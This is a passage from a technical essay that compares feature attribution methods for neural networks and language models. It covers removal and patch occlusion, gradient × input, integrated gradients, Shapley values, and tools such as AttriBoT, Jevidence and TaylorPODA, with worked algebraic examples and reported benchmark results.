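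Group removal cannot show which copy of a duplicated feature the model actually read. Suppose one network reads u and uses v only if u is missing, and another does the reverse. They have the same output for every combination of present and missing features, so every removal, single or grouped, gives the same result for both. Implementation invariance is a limitation here, because telling the networks apart requires looking inside them.

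*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether the drop from removing a passage could identify the source of a language model's claim. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing single passages scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. Removing the whole context did a little better, at 0.619 to 0.751. The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same value from another passage or from memory. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result from tasks with planted copies. Masking any one copy no longer changed the answer, but the set of copies that would have been enough could still be recovered. Removal can probably establish no more than that set in such cases.

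### Removing a patch of pixels

Patch occlusion is group removal with the groups chosen by position. By the formula above, the drop in output contains the solo effects of the patch's pixels and every joint effect that involves at least one of them, each counted once.

Every pixel in the patch then receives this same number, because a single subtraction per patch can't separate the effect of one covered pixel from another's. Deng and colleagues object that a pixel's score can therefore include joint effects that don't involve that pixel.

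The three-feature game from Gevaert and Saeys shows both properties. Its solo effects are 1, 2 and 4, and features 2 and 3 have a joint effect of 1, for a total output of 8. If features 1 and 2 form a patch, removing it lowers the output from 8 to 4, so both features score 4, although removing feature 1 by itself lowers the output by only 1. Feature 1's score includes the solo effect of feature 2 and the joint effect of features 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 form the patch instead, removing it lowers the output from 8 to 1, so the patch scores 7. Removing features 2 and 3 one at a time gives scores of 3 and 5, which add up to 8 because both include the joint effect.

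The objection is fair if someone reads the map pixel by pixel. It is weaker if the patch is treated as the feature, since the model's output drops by exactly 4 without features 1 and 2. Removing patches makes sense for photographs because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Removing one pixel may barely change the output, just as removing u does not change it when either feature suffices. Removing a patch takes out the neighbours as well, but it does not help with copies that are far apart, like the charts on pages 7 and 34.

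Removing patches of 16 by 16 pixels instead of single pixels also cuts the number of runs for a 224 by 224 image from 50,177 to 197.

### Cutting the cost for language models

The most obvious argument against removal is that it requires a separate run for every feature. Ancona and colleagues mention a version that could take hours for a single image. When a large language model's prompt contains a long document, scoring every sentence can take far more compute than generating the response did.

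Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, tried to make this affordable without giving up removal as the target. Their score is the drop in the log-probability of the model's response when a sentence or paragraph is missing from the context. They combine several ways of saving work:

- Caching. A language model reads from left to right, and what it computes for each token depends only on earlier tokens. When sentence 50 is missing, the computation for the first 49 sentences is unchanged and the program can reuse it. This saves about half the work in theory and gave a speedup of 1.6 times in practice. The scores stay the same apart from rounding.
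- Searching by paragraph. The program removes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from that shortened text.
- Using a smaller model. A model of the same family with 8 billion parameters scores the response that the 70-billion-parameter model wrote. It can supply the final scores, or it can discard unimportant sentences so that the large model has fewer to test.

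For a document of 10 paragraphs with 10 sentences each, removing every sentence in turn means processing 100 texts of 99 sentences, or 9,900 sentences in all. Removing every paragraph in turn means processing 10 texts of 90 sentences, or 900 sentences. If the program then keeps the top two paragraphs and removes each of their sentences in turn, it processes another 20 texts of 19 sentences, for a total of 1,280 sentences. That is nearly eight times less work, and using a model about a ninth of the size reduces it by roughly another factor of nine.

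The paragraph search assumes that a paragraph's removal score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Joint effects between sentences can make them differ, but the paragraph scores and the sums had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The small models' scores correlated with the large model's at 0.94 for 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for 1 billion. With all the techniques combined, Liu and colleagues report speedups of more than 300 times, which makes scoring a response about 30 times faster than generating it. They judged accuracy by whether the method found the few sources with unusually high removal scores for the large model. For a given amount of compute, it found them better than attention weights, gradients and the other methods they tested, on three question-answering datasets.

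A high average correlation can still hide the "either suffices" cases. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one changes little, and the search may discard both. If it keeps only one, the final score describes the shortened document rather than the original, and that paragraph's sentences look essential because the other paragraph is gone.

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, go further and avoid extra runs altogether once training is over. They work with "System One" models, which are language models that choose from a list of answers without writing any text. Their method learns to predict removal scores from attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the model draws on each earlier token. It has three steps:

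1. Split each document into units, such as sentences or table rows. Remove each unit in turn and record the drop in the probability of the answer the model chose.
2. For each unit, add up the attention it receives from the last position in the prompt, and do the same for the average of several positions just before it. Keep a separate total for each attention head.
3. Fit one weight per total, so that the weighted sum correlates as well as possible with the recorded drops.

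The resulting predictor is very small, with 640 weights for Jeff-1.1-Large, a model with 320 usable heads. Training used 44,747 questions containing about 379,000 units in total, which required about 424,000 runs for each model. Once trained, the predictor adds 2–7% to the time of a normal run when scoring a new document, while real removal takes 33 to 36 times as long.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence. The table gives the percentage of questions where the top-ranked unit was one people had marked. ContextCite, the strongest competitor, removes random halves of the document 128 times and fits a linear model to the results.

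| Model | Jevidence | Single removal | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff-1.1-Large | 90.3 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 88.9 | 62.9 | 79.2 |
| Jeff-1.1-Qwen-27B | 85.1 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 77.9 | 73.2 | 81.2 |

Jevidence was trained only on removal scores but can beat them because the test measures agreement with people about which passages support the answer, while a removal score measures how removing a passage affects the model's answer. Cheng and colleagues split the questions to see where the gap came from. Where removing a single marked unit lowered the answer's probability by at least 0.05, Jevidence was ahead by only 1.2 percentage points on Jeff-1.1-Large and 4.6 on Gemma-4-31B-it. On the remaining questions, it was ahead by 20–30 and 34–42 points. In those questions, the document repeats the evidence or the model can answer without it, so the marked units correctly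 get removal scores close to zero.

Another of their experiments supports this. They asked models whether a proposed answer to a question about a financial report was correct, and sometimes replaced the answer with the letter "x". With "x", Jevidence still found the relevant figures, while removal did much worse. A model can probably reject "x" without reading the report. If so, no line of the report is necessary for its decision, which removal reflects but Jevidence does not.

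Jevidence is a good way to find relevant evidence quickly, but its scores are not a substitute for removal when the question is what the model depended on. It also needs access to the model's attention, which outside users of a commercial service don't have. Someone with that access can use it to pick out a few promising units and then test each one by removing it, which takes one run per unit.

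## The case for the gradient

Jevidence can skip the extra runs only because its training included hundreds of thousands of real removals, whereas the gradient needs no training. One ordinary run of the model and one pass back through it give an estimate of every feature's removal score, whether there are two features or 50,000. People who work with linear models already multiply each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the same product, with the gradient in place of the coefficients, a "reasonable starting point" for deep networks.

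The gradient estimate of the effect of removing a feature is exact for some features and badly wrong for others. The error depends on how the output curves as the removed feature changes. Strong interactions with other features do not by themselves cause an error.

### All the derivatives at once

A model computes its output in a long series of simple steps. The backward pass goes through these steps in reverse and computes how steeply the output changes with each step's result, using the slopes already found for later steps. All the features share these intermediate slopes, so a single pass is enough to compute the slope for every feature.

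In the running example, f(u,v) = 2u + u² + v + 3u²v, let p stand for the intermediate result u². The output is then 2u + p + v + 3pv. At the input (1,1), the ordinary run gives p = 1 and an output of 7. Going backwards, the slope with respect to p is 1 + 3v = 4, and the slope with respect to v is 1 + 3p = 4. The slope of p with respect to u is 2u = 2, so u contributes 4·2 = 8 through p and 2 directly, giving a total slope of 10 with respect to u.

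A backward pass takes about as long as one or two ordinary runs. For the image with 50,176 pixels, it replaces 50,177 runs. Some gradient methods need several passes, but Ancona and colleagues point out that the number of passes does not depend on the number of features.

Both features are at distance 1 from the baseline, so gradient × input gives 10 to u and 4 to v. The true removal effects are 6 and 4, so the estimate is exact for v and too high by 4 for u.

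### When the estimate is exact

The first term in the Taylor expansion of the removal score about the input is the first derivative times the distance from the baseline. Deng and colleagues therefore describe gradient × input as a first-order Taylor attribution. The remaining terms are the error from using the first term alone. The next term is −4 for u, and there are no further terms for v.

We can state the condition for agreement without a Taylor series. Hold all the other features at their actual values, and let g(t) be the output when feature i has the value t. Then

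removal score = g(x_i) − g(b_i)

gradient × input = (x_i − b_i)·g′(x_i).

If g is a straight line between b_i and x_i, its slope everywhere equals the total rise divided by the distance, so the two scores are equal.

A curve can also give the right answer by luck. The function 2t² − t³ rises by 1 between 0 and 1, and its slope at 1 happens to be 1 as well. But if the two scores agree for every value that the feature might take, g must be a straight line. To see why, let r(t) = (g(t) − g(b_i))/(t − b_i), the average slope from the baseline to t. Its derivative is

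r′(t) = [(t − b_i)·g′(t) − (g(t) − g(b_i))] / (t − b_i)².

The numerator is gradient × input minus the removal score, and this difference is zero by assumption. So r is constant, and a function with a constant average slope from a fixed point is a straight line.

This condition involves only feature i, so the function can contain joint effects of any size. At (1,1), each feature in uv has a removal score of 1 and a slope of 1. In u + v − uv, where either feature suffices, each removal score and each slope is 0 at the same point. In the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, both methods give 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp. Whenever no feature appears to a power above one, gradient × input equals the removal score for every feature, so it has the same double counting and misleading zeros.

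Gradient × input assigns 4 to v, and 3 of that comes from v's joint effect with u. The "without interaction" label from 2021 is therefore as misleading for gradient × input as it is for removal.

Curvature in the feature's own direction does cause an error. Gradient × input is too high if g bends upwards, as it does for u, and too low if g levels off. If the second derivative stays between −M and M on the way from b_i to x_i, the error is at most ½·M·(x_i − b_i)². For u, the second derivative is 8 throughout and the distance is 1, so the bound is 4, which equals the actual error.

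### Removal as an average slope

Ancona and colleagues give a formula that connects the two scores exactly. With a general baseline, it reads

f(x) − f(x with x_i set to b_i) = (x_i − b_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i as x_i alone moves from b_i to its actual value.

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to one feature, where adding up the slope along the path gives the total rise. When v stays at 1, the slope with respect to u is 2 + 8u, which rises steadily from 2 at the baseline to 10 at the input. Its average, 6, is the removal score. Gradient × input uses the slope at the end of the path, 10, as if it applied to the whole path.

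The formula also works for networks with kinks, where the Taylor series failed. For max(0, u + v − 1.5) with v = 1, the slope with respect to u is 0 until u reaches 0.5 and 1 after that. The average slope from u = 0 to u = 1 is 0.5. Removing u lowers the output by the same amount, whereas gradient × input gives 1.

Taking the slope at more points along the path would improve the estimate, but the gradient would lose its computational advantage over removal. Each feature has its own path, so every extra point requires a separate pass for every feature, whereas removing a feature gives its exact average slope in one run. Integrated gradients avoids these separate passes by moving all the features along one shared line, which produces a different score.

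The gap between the final slope and the average slope depends on the model. Ancona and colleagues found that, of the gradient methods, gradient × input behaved most like removal in one small digit classifier with tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function). They took this as a sign that the two slopes were nearly equal in that classifier.

### Features made of several numbers

In many models a feature is a list of numbers. A colour pixel has three, and each word in the film-review classifiers that Ancona and colleagues tested has 32. They removed a word by setting all 32 numbers to zero at once. For the gradient methods, they scored each number and added up the scores.

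The straight-line condition is harder to meet when a word has more than one coordinate. Suppose a word has two coordinates, p and q, both equal to 1, and the output is pq. The output is a straight line in either coordinate when the other is fixed. But removing the word multiplies both by a factor t that goes from 1 to 0, so the output is t², which is a curve. The two gradient scores add up to 2, although removing the word lowers the output by only 1.

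So whether an interaction causes an error depends on where we draw the boundaries between features. The joint effect of p and q counts as curvature, and so causes an error in the estimate, only if they are coordinates of one feature rather than separate features.

The same applies inside a network, where the "feature" may be the output of an attention head. Zhang and Wang write the error of attribution patching for such a vector as

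½·δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where δ is the change in the vector and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives for all pairs of its coordinates. The expression δᵀHδ multiplies each entry of the table by the changes in its two coordinates and adds up the results. For pq, the only non-zero entries are the two for the pair (p,q), both equal to 1, and each coordinate changes by −1. The formula gives ½·(1 + 1) = 1. The gradient predicts a change of −2, the actual change is −1, and the difference is 1, as it should be.

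This error does not include second derivatives that pair a coordinate of one head with a coordinate of another. Zhang and Wang note that these derivatives matter only when several components change together.

### Why the estimate can overshoot

Expanding the function about the baseline shows that gradient × input multiplies each term by the feature's exponent, since differentiating u^m and multiplying by u gives m·u^m, whereas removing the feature counts the term only once.

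| Term | Value at the input | Exponent of u | Share in gradient × input for u | Share in removal score of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2u | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| u² | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| v | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3u²v | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | | 10 | 6 |

In general, if f equals its Taylor series about the baseline,

gradient × input for feature i = the sum, over all terms, of (exponent of i) × (value of the term).

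A term in u¹⁰ therefore counts ten times. The exponent of v is always 0 or 1, so v's score is right. If u and v were two coordinates of one word, the word's score would be 10 + 4 = 14, twice the effect of removing it.

The summary table in the 2023 paper by Deng and colleagues can mislead on this point, because its entry for gradient × input isn't comparable with the others. The entry is a single first-order term, which the proof derives by expanding about the input, while the other methods use terms about the baseline. If the gradient × input term were also read as being about the baseline, u would score 2 instead of 10.

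Large exponents can make the score too high or too low, depending on the signs of the terms. The function 2u − u² equals 1 at u = 1 and 0 at u = 0, so removing u lowers the output by 1. Gradient × input counts the second term twice and gives 2 − 2 = 0.

### Outputs that level off

A score of zero for a feature that produced the entire output is the best-known failure of the gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

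f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At the input x = 2, the slope is 0, so gradient × input is 0. Removing x lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its removal score is 1. The average slope along the path from 0 to 2 is ½, because the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, again gives the removal score.

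Researchers call this saturation, and it also happens in large networks. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes an image classifier that labelled a photograph "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. The pixels' gradient × input scores added up to only 0.000046, and the highest-scoring pixels lay under a bridge, away from the boat. When the researchers dimmed the photograph step by step, the probability hardly changed until the brightness fell to about a fifth of the original.

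Part of this effect comes from using a probability as the output, since a probability close to 1 has almost no room to rise. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), have no upper limit. Dividing the published sum of 0.000046 by p(1 − p), which is about 0.000039, converts it to log-odds and gives roughly 1.2. The log-odds are about 10.1 for the prediction and negative for a black image, which the network gives a probability near zero, so the total change is more than 10.1. The gradient scores still account for less than an eighth of that change, but this is a far larger share than 0.000046 out of 1.

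The fireboat example is also weaker evidence about single removals than it may seem, because dimming the photograph changes every pixel together, while a removal changes only one. If thousands of pixels provide redundant evidence for "fireboat", removing any one of them barely changes the score, and a gradient near zero is then a good estimate of that effect, as it is for u + v − uv. The gradient and the removal effect differ only when the output levels off as that one feature changes, as in the one-input network.

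### Rates and contributions

Defenders of the gradient can reply that a slope of zero is correct at x = 2, because a small change in x there does not change the output.

Ancona and colleagues accommodate this reply by distinguishing "local" attribution, which describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, from "global" attribution, which describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. For the two earlier investments, the slopes of 1.05 and 10 are local scores, and the contributions of $105,000 and $10,000 are global ones. Local scores are useful, for example, in building adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

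The gradient can be more informative than removal for questions about small changes. For example, the functions u and 3u − 2u² have the same removal score at u = 1, but their gradients there are 1 and −1.

This defence works for the raw gradient but not for gradient × input. Multiplying by the distance from the baseline turns a slope into an estimate of how much the output changes over the whole step, so Ancona and colleagues class the product as a global method. They also report that its inventors first proposed the multiplication to make heat maps sharper. It remains unclear how much of that sharpness comes from the original photograph.

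### Other methods that give the same product

Gradient × input matters more than its simplicity suggests because other methods compute the same thing. One is ε-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes the output as the total score and works back layer by layer, dividing each unit's score among the units that feed it, in proportion to each one's activation times the weight of its connection. A small constant, ε, prevents division by zero.

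Ancona and colleagues prove that ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input with the slope of each nonlinear unit replaced by the ratio of the unit's output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the input is positive and both 0 when it is negative. So if a network's only nonlinear units are ReLUs and ε is negligible, ε-LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input.

With sigmoid units, the ratio of output to input can be very different from the slope. A sigmoid whose input is 0.01 outputs about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. In their experiments, Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP did not produce meaningful scores for sigmoid or softplus networks.

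Because of this equivalence, ε-LRP in ReLU networks has the gradient's implementation invariance, but also its saturation problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* says that LRP avoids flat regions by taking large steps, but ε-LRP gives zero on that paper's own one-ReLU example.

Deng and colleagues show that Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers, scores each channel of the last convolutional layer with a similar product. It multiplies the channel's average activation by the slope of the output with respect to that average.

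Gradient × input also has completeness in ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that each layer normally adds). Multiplying the input of such a network by a nonnegative number multiplies the output by the same number, a property called nonnegative homogeneity. The gradient is therefore the same along the line from zero to the input, and averaging it there changes nothing. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses this property to compute integrated gradients from a single forward and backward pass. The scores then add up to the output, but they can still differ from the removal scores. For example, the function max(0, 2u − v) outputs 1 at (1,1), and gradient × input gives 2 to u and −1 to v. Removing u lowers the output by only 1, because the output cannot fall below zero.

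### The same problem in pruning

Decades before anyone used removal to explain predictions, researchers who wanted smaller networks had to choose between removing units one at a time and estimating the effect. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, lists Skeletonization, from 1988, among the earliest pruning methods. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. This is single-feature removal, but it measures the change in error over a training set instead of the change in output for one input. Measuring it required a pass through the whole training set for every unit, which they considered too much computation.

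They therefore imagined multiplying each unit's activation by a number α. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it is removed. They used the slope of the error with respect to α at α = 1 to estimate the effect of removing the unit. By the chain rule, that slope is the unit's activation times the derivative of the error with respect to the activation, so the estimate is, up to sign, gradient × input with a baseline of zero.

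In a test where the network needed only the first of four inputs, that input's measured relevance was 5.36 and its estimated relevance was 0.46. Both values were close to zero for the other three inputs. The estimate was far too small but picked out the right input, which is enough for pruning. In another test, Mozer and Smolensky cut a network's inputs from seven to the two it needed in all 100 attempts. Random cuts would be expected to succeed 9.5% of the time.

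Mozer and Smolensky also ran into a form of saturation. Networks are usually trained on squared error, whose slope shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target. If the output is 0.01 away from the target and removing a unit would push it a further 1 away, the squared error rises by 1.02, but the slope at the start gives an estimate of only 0.02. In one network, a unit that handled fifteen cases scored lower on relevance (0.029) than a unit that handled a single exception (0.033). When they measured relevance with the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink, the first unit scored 1.49 and the second 0.17.

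Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied the idea to single weights and met the problem in its purest form. Removing a weight w changes the error by

−g·w + ½·h·w² − …,

where g and h are the first and second derivatives of the error with respect to w. Training stops near a minimum of the error, where every g is about zero. The first-order estimate then says that every weight is useless. So they ranked weights by the second-order term, ½·h·w², which they could compute for all weights at about the cost of a gradient.

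Le Cun and colleagues' score uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, which holds the second derivative for each weight by itself. The cross terms it omits make no difference when one weight is deleted, since only that weight changes, but they matter when many are deleted together. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, the sum of the scores predicted the actual rise in error well until about 800 had been deleted. They explain that beyond that point the omitted cross terms and higher-order terms became too large.

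The inputs of a trained model are not at a minimum in this sense, so the first-order term is usually nonzero in feature attribution. Where it is zero, a second-order term may not help. In the one-ReLU network at x = 2, every derivative is zero, and the output changes only if the step in x is large enough to leave the flat region.

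## The case for dividing joint effects among features

In the running example, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 7 at the input. The removal scores add up to 10, and the gradient × input scores add up to 14. These totals exceed the output by 3 and 7, so neither set of scores can be read as shares of the output.

Completeness rules this out because it requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(b). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls it a sanity check that matters when people use the model's output as a number, and gives the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit records. Suppose a premium is $700 above the base rate. A customer who is told that one item added $600 and another added $400 has good reason to object, since those amounts total $1,000. Completeness matters less if the model only picks a label.

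The removal scores don't add up to the total only because of joint effects, so it is better to divide those effects among the features and leave the solo effects alone. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both do this. Shrinking all the scores to fit, for example from 6 and 4 to 4.2 and 2.8, is simpler but can give a feature too little credit. In the study-room model, 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, the removal scores of 5, 2 and 2 would shrink to about 2.8, 1.1 and 1.1, and the book would get less than the 3 it produces by itself. Shrinking also fails when either of two features is enough by itself, because both scores are then zero.

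### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and averages each feature's slope along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂_i f(b + α(x − b)) dα.

Here α is the fraction of the way travelled. In the example, u and v both equal α, so the slope with respect to u is 2 + 2α + 6α². Its average from α = 0 to α = 1 is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The slope with respect to v is 1 + 3α², which averages 2. The scores are 5 and 2, which sum to 7.

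Integrated gradients attributions always sum to f(x) − f(b). At any point on the straight line from b to x, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (x_i − b_i)·∂_i f over all the features. Integrating this rate along the line gives f(x) − f(b), and each feature's attribution is the integral of its own term.

The removal score of u is also an average slope, but v stays at 1 for the whole path. On the shared line, v rises from 0 to 1, so u's slope is lower until the end and averages 5 instead of 6.

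A program can approximate the average with 20 to 300 gradient calls, regardless of the number of features. Averaging also handles outputs that level off. For the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, gradient × input gives 0, but integrated gradients gives the full output of 1.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value adds the features to the baseline one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each feature adds. With N for the set of all n features,

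φ_i = Σ_{S⊆N∖{i}} [|S|!·(n − 1 − |S|)!/n!] · [f(x_{S∪{i}}) − f(x_S)].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what i adds at that point. Two features have only two orders:

| Order | Added by u | Added by v | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, then v | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| v, then u | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |

Each order starts at the baseline and ends at the input, so the additions always total f(x) − f(b), and so do their averages.

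The removal score of u, 6, is the entry for u in the second order, which is what u adds when every other feature is already present. Each of n features comes last in 1/n of the orders, so the Shapley value gives this context a weight of 1/n. That weight is half with two features and 5% with 20. In the 20-feature case, the other 95% is spread over 524,287 contexts in which at least one other feature is missing.

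A supporter of the Shapley value can object that removal measures a feature's effect in only one context. A defender of removal can reply that this is the only context that leaves the rest of the input unchanged. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also points out that the mixtures of input and baseline used to compute the Shapley value may be unlike anything the model saw in training, and speculates that this could distort the scores.

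The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ⁿ masked inputs, so people usually sample some of the orders. Even a single order takes 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

### Exponents or equal shares

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value assign the same credit for every part of the example except 3u²v, which equals 3 at the input. Integrated gradients credits 2 of this to u and 1 to v, while the Shapley value credits 1.5 to each.

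The exponents explain the first split. Along the shared line, the slope of 3u²v is 6α² with respect to u and 3α² with respect to v, and these average 2 and 1. In general, a feature's share is its exponent divided by the order of the term. The Shapley value does not depend on the exponents. When features are added one at a time, a joint effect appears when the last of its features is added. Across all orderings, each of those features is last equally often, so each gets an equal share.

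The table shows how much of a Taylor term about the baseline each method adds to the score of a feature i in that term. Deng and colleagues proved the entries for removal, integrated gradients and the Shapley value in 2023. The entries for gradient × input follow from the exponent rule derived earlier.

| Method | Weight on a pure term | Weight on a mixed term | Credit for 3u²v (u, v) | Scores (u, v) |
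|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | exponent of i | exponent of i | 6, 3 | 10, 4 |
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | exponent of i ÷ order of the term | 2, 1 | 5, 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 ÷ number of features in the term | 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5, 2.5 |

Gradient × input gives the term 3u²v a total credit of 9, three times its value, because the term has order three. Dividing each feature's credit by three gives the integrated gradients credits. Removal gives the same term a total credit of 6, twice its value, because the term has two features, and dividing by two gives the Shapley credits. Integrated gradients therefore corrects gradient × input by dividing out the overcounting of each term, and the Shapley value corrects removal in the same way.

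Both splits depend on how the input is described. If u is the side length of a square plot of land, replacing it with the area w = u² leaves the predictions unchanged but turns 3u²v into 3wv. Integrated gradients then divides this term equally, giving scores of 4.5 and 2.5. The Shapley value does not change, since it uses only the outputs with each feature present or absent, but it does depend on what counts as one feature. If u² were the product of two separate features, u₁ and u₂, the Shapley value would divide 3u₁u₂v into three equal parts. Together, u₁ and u₂ would get 2, the same amount that integrated gradients gives u from 3u²v.

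Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0,0) and an input of (1,3), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives ½ to each feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients, calls it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

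Each method also has a uniqueness theorem in its favour. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies linearity and completeness, gives features with no effect a score of zero, and gives interchangeable features equal scores. Among methods that use a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients treats interchangeable features alike.

The theorems are consistent because they define "interchangeable" differently. For the Shapley value, two features are interchangeable if swapping them leaves the outputs on masked inputs unchanged, as it does for 3u²v at (1,1). For integrated gradients, swapping them must leave the whole function unchanged, but swapping u and v turns 3u²v into 3v²u, a different function. The theorem for integrated gradients also excludes averages over several paths. Without that restriction, the Shapley value would qualify too, since it averages over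 paths that change one feature at a time.

### Three principles for a fair division

In their 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues proposed three principles for judging how a method distributes effects:

- A feature's solo effect should go entirely to that feature.
- A joint effect should go only to the features involved in it.
- The shares of a joint effect should add up to the whole of it.

They found that the Shapley value, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT Rescale meet all three. Within a single layer of a network, DeepLIFT Rescale uses the same weights as integrated gradients. Single-feature removal meets the first two but fails the third because it double-counts joint effects. Occlusion by patches also breaks the second principle, and so does LRP-αβ, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

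The experimental support comes from the 2021 paper. Deng and colleagues compared methods on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that methods that followed more principles performed better. But the 2021 paper used different principles, which were low approximation error, correct assignment of the Taylor terms, and an unbiased choice of baseline. A method can satisfy one more of these principles by averaging over several baselines, without changing how it divides joint effects. The 2021 paper also criticized removal for leaving interactions out, but the 2023 paper reversed that judgement. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for dividing joint effects specifically.

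### Whether to divide at all

The third principle assumes that joint effects should be divided, which a defender of removal would dispute. In the example, removing either feature eliminates all 3 units of the joint effect, whereas no single addition or removal of u changes the output by 4.5 or 5.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 to divide what a group of players gains together. Economists have since used both methods to share the cost of a project among its participants, who must pay the whole bill between them, including the joint costs. Nobody has to pay for a model's output, so a reason to divide it must come from how people use the scores, as in the insurance example.

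Dividing joint effects avoids the misleading zeros that removal produces when either feature suffices, but it produces misleading zeros in other cases. The function u + v − 2uv outputs 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. At (1,1), each feature gets its solo effect of 1 plus half of the joint effect of −2, so both methods give it a score of 0. Yet removing either feature raises the output from 0 to 1, so each feature's removal score is −1.

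The principles also do not determine which of the two divisions to use, and they allow countless others. If u gets a fraction s of the joint effect, the scores are 3 + 3s for u and 4 − 3s for v, and every s from 0 to 1 satisfies all three principles. When s is below one sixth, v ranks above u.

### Shares fitted to each input

If the shares are not fixed, they can be chosen to suit a purpose. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos (2025), in *TaylorPODA*, argue that any fixed rule, including equal shares, can be arbitrary for the input at hand. Their method keeps three postulates that closely match the principles above. "Precision" assigns each solo effect to its own feature, "federation" divides each joint effect only among the features involved, and "zero-discrepancy" is completeness. They add "adaptation", which makes the shares adjustable.

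Each feature i in a set S has a weight ξ_{i,S} between 0 and 1, and the weights within a set sum to 1. The score is

f(x) − f(x with x_i set to b_i) − Σ (1 − ξ_{i,S})·H(S),

where the sum covers every set of two or more features that contains i. So the method starts from the removal score and subtracts the part of each joint effect that goes to other features. For u, the score is 6 − 3(1 − ξ). A weight of ½ gives the Shapley value of 4.5, and a weight of ⅔ gives the 5 of integrated gradients.

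Tang and colleagues choose the weights separately for each input. They rank the features by the size of their scores, reveal them to the model one at a time, highest first, and add up how far the model's output is from its prediction on the full input after each step. They call this total AUP, and a lower value is better. They try random sets of weights and keep the set with the lowest AUP.

In the running example, with zero for an absent feature, revealing u first leaves errors of 4 and then 0, while revealing v first leaves errors of 6 and then 0. Any weight for u above one sixth ranks u first. AUP depends only on the ranking, so every score for u between 3.5 and 6 is equally good by this measure. Here it can determine which feature has the larger score, but it leaves their sizes to chance.

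Tang and colleagues tested the method on small networks trained on six datasets. The table shows the average AUP for 100 inputs held out from training. WeightedSHAP, an earlier method, averages a feature's effects over the same contexts as the Shapley value but adjusts the contexts' weights, so it does not satisfy completeness.

| Dataset | Removal | Shapley value | WeightedSHAP | TaylorPODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
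| Cancer | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.519 | 0.601 |
| Rice | 0.595 | 0.668 | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| Titanic | 0.530 | 0.516 | 0.392 | 0.444 |
| Abalone | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.104 | 0.092 |
| California | 0.171 | 0.186 | 0.133 | 0.154 |
| Concrete | 0.373 | 0.274 | 0.226 | 0.221 |

TaylorPODA had a better AUP than the Shapley value on all six datasets, as expected, because its weights were chosen to lower AUP. WeightedSHAP, which is also adjusted to AUP, did best on four of the six, although it is not complete. Removal did better than the Shapley value on four datasets, but among these four the 95% confidence intervals were clearly separate only for the cancer data. The Shapley value was clearly better than removal on the concrete data. On a related measure of error that neither adjustable method optimised directly, TaylorPODA still beat the Shapley value on all three regression datasets (abalone, California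 and concrete). These results suggest that adjusting the shares helps to rank features, but they give little evidence that completeness does.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the joint effect of every set of features. For images of 784 pixels, Tang and colleagues used only sets up to a certain size. Under their formula, the joint effect of any larger set then remains in the score of every feature in that set, as it does under removal, so the scores may no longer sum exactly to the output.

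### What complete scores cannot reveal

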